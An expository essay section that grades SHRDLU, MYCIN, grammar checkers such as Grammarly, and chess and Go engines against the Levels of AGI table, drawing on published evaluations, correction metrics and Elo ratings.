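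The Commission released the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised to update them as new cases come up. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

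The amendment contains a hint that older kinds of program can count as AI. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a new list of codes for the organisations that check high-risk systems before sale. One code covers AI systems based on "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" as well as those based on search and optimisation. Another provision sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems that don't involve training models. Both provisions would be odd if only programs that learn could be AI. This weakens the case for excluding the chess program, although Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems still starts from the premise that not all software qualifies.

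Legislators define AI to decide which software to regulate, so we can't use their definition to judge whether Morris and colleagues classified a program correctly. Both groups exclude the calculator from AI and include at least some programs that run on hand-written rules.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

SHRDLU's simulated table held blocks, pyramids and a box, and the program had a single hand to move them. When a user typed a command to pick up a big red block, the program did roughly the following.

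1. It parsed the sentence. Winograd had written the grammar as a set of procedures, one for each kind of phrase, and these identified "a big red block" as the object of "pick up". The parser could consult the meaning of the words and the state of the scene as it went, which let it discard readings that made no sense.
2. It translated the result into a small program in a language called Micro-Planner. This program looked for an object that was a block, red and big, and then set the goal of picking it up.
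3. It worked backwards from the goal. To grasp a block, the hand had to be empty and nothing could be on top of the block. In Winograd's published example there was a green block in the way, so SHRDLU set itself the goal of clearing the top, which in turn required a free space for the green block. If a choice led nowhere, it went back and tried another.
4. It carried out the moves and kept a record of which goal each one served.

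SHRDLU used the record to answer questions about its actions. If the user asked why it had moved a block, it gave the goal that the move served. If the user kept asking why, it gave the reason for each goal in turn until it reached the original command. SHRDLU could also use earlier sentences to work out what "it" referred to. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program built one on request.

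This was astonishing in 1970, but the published conversation makes SHRDLU look more capable than it was. Winograd later told an interviewer that he had worked through the conversation line by line. He said that a question close to one in it would probably have worked, but that he had never tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use.

The program had more basic limits than its small vocabulary. It had a complete and correct record of where every block was, so it never had to handle uncertainty or mistaken observations. Users could tell it that they owned certain blocks, and it correctly inferred which others they owned, but "own" was only a label with no connection to buying, lending or theft. Someone had to program each new word's meaning by hand and make it work with all the others, which became unmanageable in any world larger than the table top.

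Level 1 requires a program to match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person. SHRDLU almost certainly falls short if the task is to follow typed commands about a set of toy blocks. An adult who reads English but has never seen the blocks could carry out every command in Winograd's example, and many others that SHRDLU would have rejected because of an unknown word or unfamiliar construction.

The table has no row for an AI program that performs worse than an untrained person, as SHRDLU does. The only row below level 1 is "No AI", and SHRDLU is AI by most people's standards. Many early AI programs must also fail to fit the table, since most research on a hard task begins with performance this poor.

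SHRDLU's placement would be justified if the task were defined more narrowly. On sentences that fit its grammar and vocabulary, SHRDLU may have been as good as most people, or better. For example, it correctly answered whether the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports supports anything green, a question of Winograd's that most people have to read twice.

### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a better-documented rule-based system, shows what the technique could achieve. Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They wanted to find out how close a program could come to expert performance if its medical knowledge consisted of rules.

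MYCIN had several hundred of them. Each one was an if-then statement with a number attached, the certainty factor, which ran from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). One rule concerns *Bacteroides*, a bacterium that lives in the gut:

- **If** the organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), **and** it is rod-shaped, **and** it grows without oxygen,
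- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN reached this rule by starting from a question, such as what the organism was. It collected all the rules that were relevant to the answer and checked their conditions one by one. If other rules could establish a condition, it tried those first. Otherwise it prompted the doctor for the information.

Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, but only 0.8 certain that it grows without oxygen. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN used the lowest value, here 0.8. The rule applied because 0.8 was above the cut-off of 0.2. MYCIN then multiplied 0.8 by the rule's certainty of 0.6 to get a certainty of 0.48 for the conclusion.

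A second rule might then give independent support. For example, one rule supported *Bacteroides* with a certainty factor of 0.7 if the patient had a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism had probably entered through the gut. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors, x and y, with the formula x + y(1 − x). If the second rule's conditions are all certain, the combined factor is 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.84.

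Each piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the order doesn't matter. But the formula treats the rules as independent evidence, so if two of them rest on the same fact, MYCIN counts that fact twice and its certainty score comes out too high. Once it had a list of likely organisms, MYCIN chose drugs to cover them, taking into account factors such as allergies, age and pregnancy.

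### A blinded comparison with specialists

MYCIN is easier to grade than SHRDLU because researchers measured how well people did the same task. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors on ten cases of meningitis and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer.

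A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty members who specialised in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The human prescribers could use any books and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

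Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The judges saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that a computer had produced any of them. Each judge first chose their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
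|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

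MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group. This shows that the prescribers were not all equally good, as the student's score already suggested, but not that MYCIN was better than that specialist. With only ten cases, a slightly different selection of cases could have changed the order.

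The low scores also reflect disagreement among experts on difficult cases. The faculty members averaged 55.5 percent, so other specialists rejected nearly half of their prescriptions. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval, it had recommended penicillin alone, which covered the organism, but at least half of the judges preferred two drugs.

The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they prescribed more drugs to achieve this. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. This is reasonable when a patient may die, since doctors can stop a drug once they know the organism, but it exposes patients to more side effects.

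Skilled adults, for this task, are presumably doctors who specialise in infectious diseases. MYCIN did at least as well as the typical specialist in the study, which is good evidence that it belongs at level 2 in the table. The result isn't enough to place it at level 3, even if its narrow lead was real. If 45 percent of all specialists were better than MYCIN, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of beating five specialists drawn at random (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

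MYCIN could be graded higher because the Stanford specialists were a strong group, and three of the five would have qualified as judges under the study's own criteria. It would also rank higher against all doctors who might have to treat meningitis. However, people had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the task was to choose drugs from a summary, not to care for a patient.

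MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues did not settle whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible. None of this lowers its grade, because Morris and colleagues judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment.

Another well-known expert system, R1 (later called XCON), did go into use at Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked computer orders and worked out which parts each machine needed and where they should go. By 1986 it had reportedly processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. That is impressive for hand-written rules, but we can't assign it a performance level without knowing how often the company's technicians got the same orders right.

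### Whether level 1 names a technique

The level 1 cell has two entries, "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI) and "simple rule-based systems, e.g., SHRDLU". The first describes a way of building programs, although the table's classifications are not supposed to depend on how programs work. If it means that all GOFAI programs perform like beginners, it is wrong, because MYCIN is GOFAI by any usual definition and its results put it at level 2 at least.

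Morris and colleagues can reasonably defend their classification. They describe the placements as approximate, and one entry covers only *simple* systems, which MYCIN arguably wasn't. They also put Deep Blue at level 4 despite its hand-written evaluation, so they must accept that rules written by people can exceed level 1. The cell may just be shorthand for the typical early program.

The cell is still wrong, though those replies excuse it. The word "simple" applies only to the second entry, and it too describes how a program works, not how well it performs. It also doesn't fit the example, SHRDLU, which was one of the most elaborate programs of its time. A calculator is far less complicated and uses much simpler rules, yet it outperforms everyone at its task.

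Naming particular programs and tasks, as in most other cells in the column, would easily fix the cell. For SHRDLU, a tester could ask strangers to write a hundred commands about the blocks, then give them to the program and to adults who had never seen it. If the commands could use any ordinary English, SHRDLU would probably do much worse than the adults, and the table would need a new row between "No AI" and level 1.

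## Spelling and grammar checkers at the expert level

Morris and colleagues put "spelling & grammar checkers such as Grammarly" at level 3, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but they report no test to support this rating and don't say which task they mean. A checker finds strings of letters that aren't words and real words in the wrong place (such as "their" for "there"), and it corrects grammar and style. Programs overtook people at the first task long ago, but how they compare on the others is much less clear.

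### Finding and correcting non-words

The simplest checker looks up each word in a list and marks those it doesn't find. It catches "graffe" on page 400 as reliably as on page 1, while a human proofreader gets tired and tends to see the intended word. Suppose a manuscript of 300,000 words contains 300 non-words. A proofreader who catches 95 percent of them misses 15, but the lookup misses none and takes seconds. The checker is at level 5 on this task, if a word list counts as AI.

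The lookup also flags correctly spelled names and technical terms. A longer word list reduces these false alarms but hides more real errors. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so a checker with a very large dictionary accepts "thew queen".

To correct a non-word, the checker has to guess which word the writer meant. It usually starts with words a small edit distance away. Edit distance is the number of single-letter changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two neighbours) needed to turn one string into another. Most misspellings are one change away from the intended word. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "acress", which is one change away from six English words.

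The noisy channel model, which researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM applied to spelling around 1990, treats a misspelling as a correct word that has passed through a distorting channel. If x is the string on the page, the best guess is the word w with the highest P(w given x). By Bayes' rule, this is P(x given w) × P(w) / P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the program only needs to compare P(x given w) × P(w). It estimates P(x given w) from records of past typing errors and P(w) from word counts in a large collection of texts.

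| Candidate | Slip that would produce "acress" | P(x given w) | P(w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | "t" left out | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s", in either of two places | 0.0000663 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 |
| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | first two letters swapped | 0.00000164 | 0.00000170 | 0.0028 |
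| cress | extra "a" | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.00078 |

"Across" narrowly gets the highest score because it is so common. But the writer meant "actress", in a description of a "versatile acress whose" sass and glamour had defined her. The program can fix this by replacing P(w) with the probability of the word in its context. "Actress" and "across" are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0010 and "across" with a probability of only 0.000006. With this change, "actress" comes out about 2,000 times as probable as "across".

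### Real words in the wrong place

Studies that Jurafsky and Martin cite suggest that 25 to 40 percent of spelling errors produce another English word, as in "fifteen minuets". A dictionary can't catch these, so the checker has to treat every word as a possible error and estimate the chance that the writer meant it.

Suppose the text contains "two of thew" and the writer types 95 percent of words correctly. If the writer meant "thew", the chance of typing it is 0.95, but "thew" follows "two of" about once in 10 million times, so the product is about 0.000000095. "The" follows "two of" almost half the time (0.48), and the chance of typing "thew" instead is 0.000007, so the product is about 0.0000033. The second product is 35 times as large, so the program changes the word to "the".

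The same calculation would keep "thew" for a writer who made a hundredth as many errors. A checker therefore needs an estimate of the writer's error rate. If the estimate is too high, the checker replaces rare but correct words, especially names, with common ones. Practical systems reduce these mistakes by changing a word only if the alternative is much more probable than the original.

People rarely confuse "their" and "there" when asked which is right, but they overlook such errors in their own writing. A program might therefore beat most adults on a long document and only tie with them on a short quiz.

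### From rules to neural networks

Grammar is harder to check than spelling because an error may involve several words and have several good corrections. Early grammar checkers compared sentences with patterns that people had written by hand. In the CoNLL-2014 competition, systems had to correct every error in a set of student essays, and by then the leading ones mixed methods. According to *Sentence-Level Grammatical Error Identification as Sequence-to-Sequence Correction* (2016), one combined rules with software that "translated" faulty English into correct English, then ranked the results with a model of which word sequences are common on the web. Another used separate classifiers for particular types of error.

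Neural networks then replaced earlier methods for the translation. A rewriting network reads the whole sentence and produces a corrected version word by word. This lets it make almost any change, but it is slow because it has to generate every word, including the majority that stay the same.

*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020), by four researchers at Grammarly, proposed tagging the edits instead. Its network gives each word one of 5,000 tags. Most tags mean replacing the word with a particular word or adding a particular word after it. Others mean keeping the word, deleting it, or changing its grammar, such as making a noun singular. The program applies the tags and runs again, because some corrections depend on others.

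GECToR's first pass turns "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-years old boy goes school". The second pass changes "years" to "year", adds a hyphen and inserts "to", and the third adds the full stop. The program was up to ten times as fast as a leading rewriting network.

A tagger can only insert words that have a tag, which limits how well it can correct misspellings. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) therefore adds a tag that passes the misspelt word to a separate spelling corrector.

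Grammarly's commercial checker has changed too. *Writing on steroids?* (Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert, 2023) describes a 2015 Grammarly patent for a system that sorts errors into types and grades each from "very low" to "critical". It rates confusing "there", "their" and "they're" as critical and a misspelling as low. By 2022 the company was advertising deep learning, and in 2023 it added a text generator built on a large language model.

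### Precision, recall and F0.5

Researchers usually score grammar correction by comparing a program's changes with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the program's changes that match the annotators' corrections. Recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the program makes. If a text has 100 errors and a program makes 50 changes, 40 of them right, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4.

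The F0.5 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

For this program, that is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A program with the opposite profile, a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, scores only 0.44. The formula favours precision because researchers consider accuracy more important in a checker than correcting every error. Published scores are often multiplied by 100.

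A program can therefore raise its F0.5 by making fewer corrections. After training GECToR, Omelianchuk and colleagues made it less likely to change text, mainly by raising the probability of the "keep" tag. Its recall on the CoNLL-2014 essays fell from 49.9 to 40.2 percent, but its precision rose from 66.7 to 77.5 percent and its F0.5 from 62.5 to 65.3. The higher-scoring version missed about 60 percent of the annotators' corrections, which would probably be unacceptable from a human editor.

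### Ten people correct the same essays

A program's F0.5 score means little unless we know how people would score on the same task. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015), Bryant and Ng had ten native speakers of British English correct all 50 essays from CoNLL-2014. Many of them had a background in language teaching, proofreading or linguistics. Twenty-five students in Singapore who were not native English speakers wrote the essays. Each essay was about 600 words long and took around 45 minutes to correct.

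One annotator made 5,560 edits and another made only 2,391. The competition's two official annotators were among those who made the fewest, so the original answer key favours programs that leave sentences alone.

On a poster about the study, Bryant and Ng show how ten annotators edited the sentence "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today". The annotators' versions included "plays an important role", "plays a vital role" and "plays a vitally important role", and one annotator changed nothing. Another sentence from the essays ended up with ten different versions, each acceptable to the annotator who wrote it.

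Bryant and Ng then scored the annotators as if they were programs. Against one colleague's corrections, the average annotator had an F0.5 of only 45.9. Against nine colleagues' corrections, with the closest match used for each sentence, the average rose to 72.6. The same change raised the score of the best system from the competition from 28.2 to 53.5, about 74 percent of the human score.

Much of the gap between the annotators' score of 72.6 and 100 comes from good corrections that none of the other nine happened to choose, so the score doesn't mean that they got more than a quarter of the corrections wrong. They scored almost 90 on noun number and subject-verb agreement, where the correction usually just adds or removes an "s", but far lower on word choice and word order.

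Other studies found disagreement at earlier and later steps. *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing* (2016) reports that trained annotators can disagree even on how many errors a text has and where they are. For *METC* (2026), professional annotators judged whether programs had given each edit the right label, such as "verb tense". On English text, they agreed with each other 65.1 percent of the time.

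F0.5 therefore measures how closely someone's corrections resemble those of other annotators. It detects bad correctors reasonably well, because they make changes that nobody else would make. A level 3 rating, however, requires distinguishing good correctors from very good ones, and F0.5 does this poorly because an editor who finds a better phrase than all nine colleagues loses points for it.

### The claim of human-level correction

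Three years later, *Reaching Human-level Performance in Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (Ge, Wei and Zhou, 2018) reported that a network that rewrites sentences had an F0.5 of 75.7, compared with 72.6 for human annotators. The network was scored against all ten annotators, while each annotator was scored against only the other nine. When scored against nine, the network had 74.8, still about two points ahead. On a second test, which rewards fluent sentences, the network scored 62.42 and people scored 62.37. The researchers ran a separate spelling checker over the sentences before that test.

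The network reached its score in a different way from the annotators. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) describes an earlier system that made up for low recall with high precision, and warns that such systems may miss obvious errors. Ge and colleagues give recall by type of error for another version of their network, which also beat the human score. Measured against the two official annotators, it made 54 percent of the corrections to noun number, only 9 percent of those to word choice, and none of those to run-on sentences. The designers of these systems were trying to maximise F0.5, which is not a goal of people correcting an essay.

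The human score is also an average. If the annotators represent skilled adults, beating their average is evidence for level 2. Level 3 requires beating about nine in ten of them, and Ge and colleagues don't compare the network with each annotator separately. Even beating all ten annotators would not be enough, because it takes about 30 wins out of 30 to establish the 90th percentile.

The case for level 3 is stronger if skilled adults are people who are literate and fluent in English, which is how Morris and colleagues define them for writing. Teachers and proofreaders surely correct grammar better than most fluent adults, so I expect a program that equals them to be at the 90th percentile of this larger group. But nobody has given these essays to a sample of ordinary adults.

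By 2023 a network trained on corrections scored well above the human average on the ten-annotator test, according to *Efficient Grammatical Error Correction Via Multi-Task Training and Optimized Training Schedule* (2023). ChatGPT scored slightly below that average. Its corrections were often reasonable, but it changed far more than necessary.

### Language models that correct too much

Newer language models also overcorrect. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. When told only to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, the models also swapped in synonyms and polished the style. Gemini's score rose by almost 19 points when the prompt included detailed instructions about what to leave alone, a few examples, and 15 sentences at a time instead of one.

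The following scores are all for the CoNLL-2014 essays, with the two official annotators' corrections as the answer key, so they can't be compared with the human score of 72.6. Karpo and Chernodub, and Ge and colleagues, also report the other systems' scores.

| Year | System | Method | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Cambridge University | Rules and statistical translation | 37.3 |
| 2016 | AMU | Statistical translation | 49.5 |
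| 2018 | Ge and colleagues | Neural rewriting | 60.0 |
| 2020 | GECToR | Neural tagging | 65.3 |
| 2025 | Mistral 7B | Language model with extra training on corrections | 70.3 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model, simple instruction | 48.3 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model, detailed instructions | 67.1 |

Gemini, one of the strongest language models of early 2026, scored lower with the simple instruction than a statistical system from 2016, though hardly anyone would choose the older system to correct an important letter. The same model, with the same knowledge of English, scored higher with the other instructions because it learned from them what kind of correction the test rewards.

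Karpo and Chernodub did not ask people to judge the results, so their study can't show whether the extra changes made the essays worse. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, studied this question using GPT-4o, an older model that they had trained further on corrections. They took 1,730 cases where its output differed from the answer key. Two other language models compared the versions, and human experts decided the cases where those two models disagreed.

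The judges preferred GPT-4o's correction in 36 percent of cases and the answer key's in 26 percent, and rated the two equally good in 38 percent. So they rated about three quarters of the corrections that F0.5 counts as wrong at least as good as the official ones. The judges were themselves language models, which may be biased towards text by other language models, but their verdicts matched those of human experts 82 percent of the time.

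GPT-4o made 96 percent of the spelling corrections in the answer key and about 85 percent of the subject-verb agreement corrections, but only 48 percent of the verb replacements and 41 percent of the noun replacements. People disagree most about these replacements, so some of the apparent misses will be good alternatives, and the low figures don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was bad at choosing words.

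### Which Grammarly, at which task

Commercial checkers tend to do less well in tests. A research summary from Liberty University cites a 2020 study in which Grammarly flagged fewer than half of the errors in writing samples. In another study, Grammarly was the most accurate of five apps, at only 44.4 percent. None of the five scored above 11 percent on errors in sentence structure or 25 percent on errors in meaning.

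Missing half the errors doesn't rule out a high level, since GECToR missed even more and had a good F0.5. But a competent editor would surely notice more than a quarter of the errors of meaning. Editors also notice when a paragraph contradicts the previous page, or when a missing "not" reverses the advice in a medical leaflet. The checkers in that study were probably at level 1 for this kind of editing. Today's language models are likely much better at it, though the studies above don't test them on it.

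Grammarly was therefore superhuman at one of its tasks and probably a beginner at another. Morris and colleagues grade a general system by its minimum performance over most tasks, but they give no rule for a narrow product that does several things. Level 3 is halfway between the two extremes and may be a compromise. Usefulness doesn't settle the grade, because in their table on autonomy they suggest that a level 2 system is probably good enough for people to revise their writing with a grammar checker.

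The product's name doesn't identify a single program either, because the free and paid versions give different feedback. Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert ran 91 letters by advanced learners of English through the paid version, and first had to choose settings for the type of text, purpose, audience and formality. They found it useful as a supplement, but concluded that its makers had designed it with native speakers in mind, so the feedback didn't always suit learners. A checker might therefore deserve a higher grade on a native speaker's email than on a learner's essay.

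More recent research also doesn't show what percentage of human editors spelling and grammar checkers would beat. Prasetya, Syarif and Mayof (2026) studied 300 students who used either ChatGPT or Grammarly for four weeks. This design can show which tool helps students more, but not how either ranks against human editors.

The entry in the Levels of AGI table refers to Grammarly as it was in 2023. The company renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025, but the writing aid is still called Grammarly. Because the checker runs mainly on the company's servers, outsiders can no longer test the 2023 version against a sample of editors.

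## Chess and Go engines between the 99th percentile and superhuman

Chess and Go programs are easier to grade than grammar checkers because games have clear winners and the best human players are already ranked. The Levels of AGI table puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo at level 4 and Stockfish and AlphaZero at level 5, but Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference. It can't depend on how the programs work, because the levels are based on capabilities, not processes. Knowing how the programs work does help explain their weaknesses, however.

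### How engines choose a move

Chess engines traditionally use minimax, which chooses a move by assuming the opponent will make the best reply. Alpha-beta pruning is a shortcut that finds the same move with much less computation. Suppose the program can play move A or B, and higher scores are better for it.

1. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions scored +3 and +5. The opponent would choose the first, so A is worth +3.
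2. The program looks at one reply to B and finds that it leads to a position scored +1.
3. B is therefore worth +1 at most, which is less than A. The program skips all the other replies to B.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) leads to about 2.25 trillion final positions. If the engine always tries the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 3 million. Real engines don't order moves perfectly, but they still search much deeper than they could without pruning.

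Deep Blue searched up to about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. It scored them with some 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on an open file. IBM's engineers and their grandmaster advisers set the weight of most features by hand.

Stockfish also uses alpha-beta search, and until 2020 people wrote its evaluation function too. It then adopted a small neural network trained to score positions using examples scored by other engine searches. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

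AlphaZero has a much larger network, which takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The program starts with random play and learns from games against itself. It searches by extending one line of play at a time, and at each position in the line it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the lines that began with this move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

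For example, suppose c is 1 and results range from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). After 100 tries, one move has Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and n = 80, which gives 0.55 + 5/81, or about 0.61. Another has Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and n = 19, which gives 0.50 + 3/20 = 0.65. The search tries the second move next, even though its results have been worse. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

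This method needs to examine far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, reports that the program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The method also works for more than one game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good rules of thumb for scoring Go positions, so programs had to learn to score them from records of human games, as AlphaGo first did, or from self-play.

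### Match records

| Year | Program | Opponent | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | Lost 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | Won 3.5–2.5 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European Go champion | Won 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players | Won 4–1 |
| 2016–17 | AlphaGo, "Master" version | Leading professionals, in fast online games | Won 60–0 |
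| 2017 | AlphaGo, "Master" version | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Won 3–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | Won 100–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The AlphaGo that beat Ke | Won 89–11 |
| 2018 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost at least one game to a human champion, while AlphaZero and the Stockfish of 2023 have no such losses on record. This may be why the two pairs are on different levels, but it is a poor reason. Kasparov was the best player in the world for about 20 years and lost many games. If "outperforms 100% of humans" meant never losing a game, no human champion could have outperformed everyone else. The sensible requirement is that the program would score more than half the points in a long match against any human.

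Deep Blue may not have met this requirement. In the 1997 match it won two games, lost one and drew three. Two equally strong players would each have an even chance of winning at least two of three decisive games, so the result is hardly any evidence that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov. Kasparov also resigned one game in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw, and a draw would have tied the match. His 1996 win over Deep Blue is weak evidence about the later machine, because IBM had made it faster and reworked its evaluation. Deep Blue was clearly above the 99th percentile of skilled players, so level 4 is a fair grade for what it demonstrated.

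AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol doesn't by itself show that it was superhuman, because a player only as strong as Lee would do at least that well about 19 percent of the time. But the 2017 version won all 63 of its games against leading professionals, which no player of human strength could expect to do.

Morris and colleagues cite two papers for AlphaGo, and the 2017 one describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and easily beat all earlier versions. If the entry includes that program, level 4 is wrong. AlphaZero, which they place one level higher, was only slightly better at Go than an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 of 100 games. The version that won 89–11 had trained for 40 days, and DeepMind rated it nearly 700 points above the three-day version. The best AlphaGo was therefore probably stronger at Go than AlphaZero.

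### What an Elo rating means

The points in such comparisons come from the Elo system, which estimates strength from results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a player rated 800 points higher has 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, an expected score of 0.99 could mean 99 wins and one loss, or 98 wins and two draws.

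The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. AlphaZero scored 574.5 points in its 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, or 0.5745 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points. The lead is small because most of the games were draws. Stockfish has improved greatly since then, and the 2023 version in the table was probably stronger than AlphaZero. Nobody can test this because DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

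At the end of 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, had a chess rating of about 2840. Stockfish had a rating of roughly 3640 on one of the main engine lists. These ratings cannot be compared directly because they come from separate lists. If they were on the same list, the Elo formula would predict that Carlsen would score one point in 100 games against Stockfish. Elo predicts results only from the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged. Only games between people and engines can connect the lists, and there have been few serious ones since 2006.

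Engines and people are also rated under different conditions. An engine's rating depends on its hardware and time per move, and testers often make engines start from prepared openings to reduce draws. Nobody has carefully checked the formula for gaps as large as 800 points between people and engines. Carlsen might do better than it predicts if he played only for draws, or worse because an engine would not make human mistakes.

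### Superhuman without a match

No reigning world champion has played a serious match against Stockfish on equal terms, so its superhuman status is an inference. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006. Newer engines beat the engines of that time by huge margins, and today's engines beat those. The inference depends on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is safe in chess because so many engines and people have played each other, but it can fail.

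*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) sets out such a chain in detail for KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo works much like AlphaZero, and its search is measured in visits, the number of lines it tries per move.

1. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the top 30 professionals. Wang and his co-authors assumed that it would win at least 90 percent of games against the best player in the world, which is a lead of about 400 points. The best player was at 3845, so ELF OpenGo was at 4245 or more.
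2. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which puts it at 4395.
3. An early KataGo was slightly better than that version, so it was also at 4395 or more.
4. Games between versions of KataGo put the strongest one at about 4500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above any person.

Only the first step involves people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that winning 20 games out of 20 is compatible with a true win rate of 83 percent, which would mean a lead of only about 277 Elo points. Even then, KataGo would be more than 500 points ahead of the best human player, so it would still rate as superhuman.

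The same method worked badly for a replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 lines per move and had never played a person. Linking the replica to human players through GnuGo, an old program, gave it a rating of 3174, around 300th in the world. Using another program, Pachi, gave 3813, close to the top player, or 3419 under a different assumption about Pachi. Using AlphaGo's match against Lee put the replica slightly above Lee. Each of these chains includes a very large rating gap or several programs, so small errors add up.

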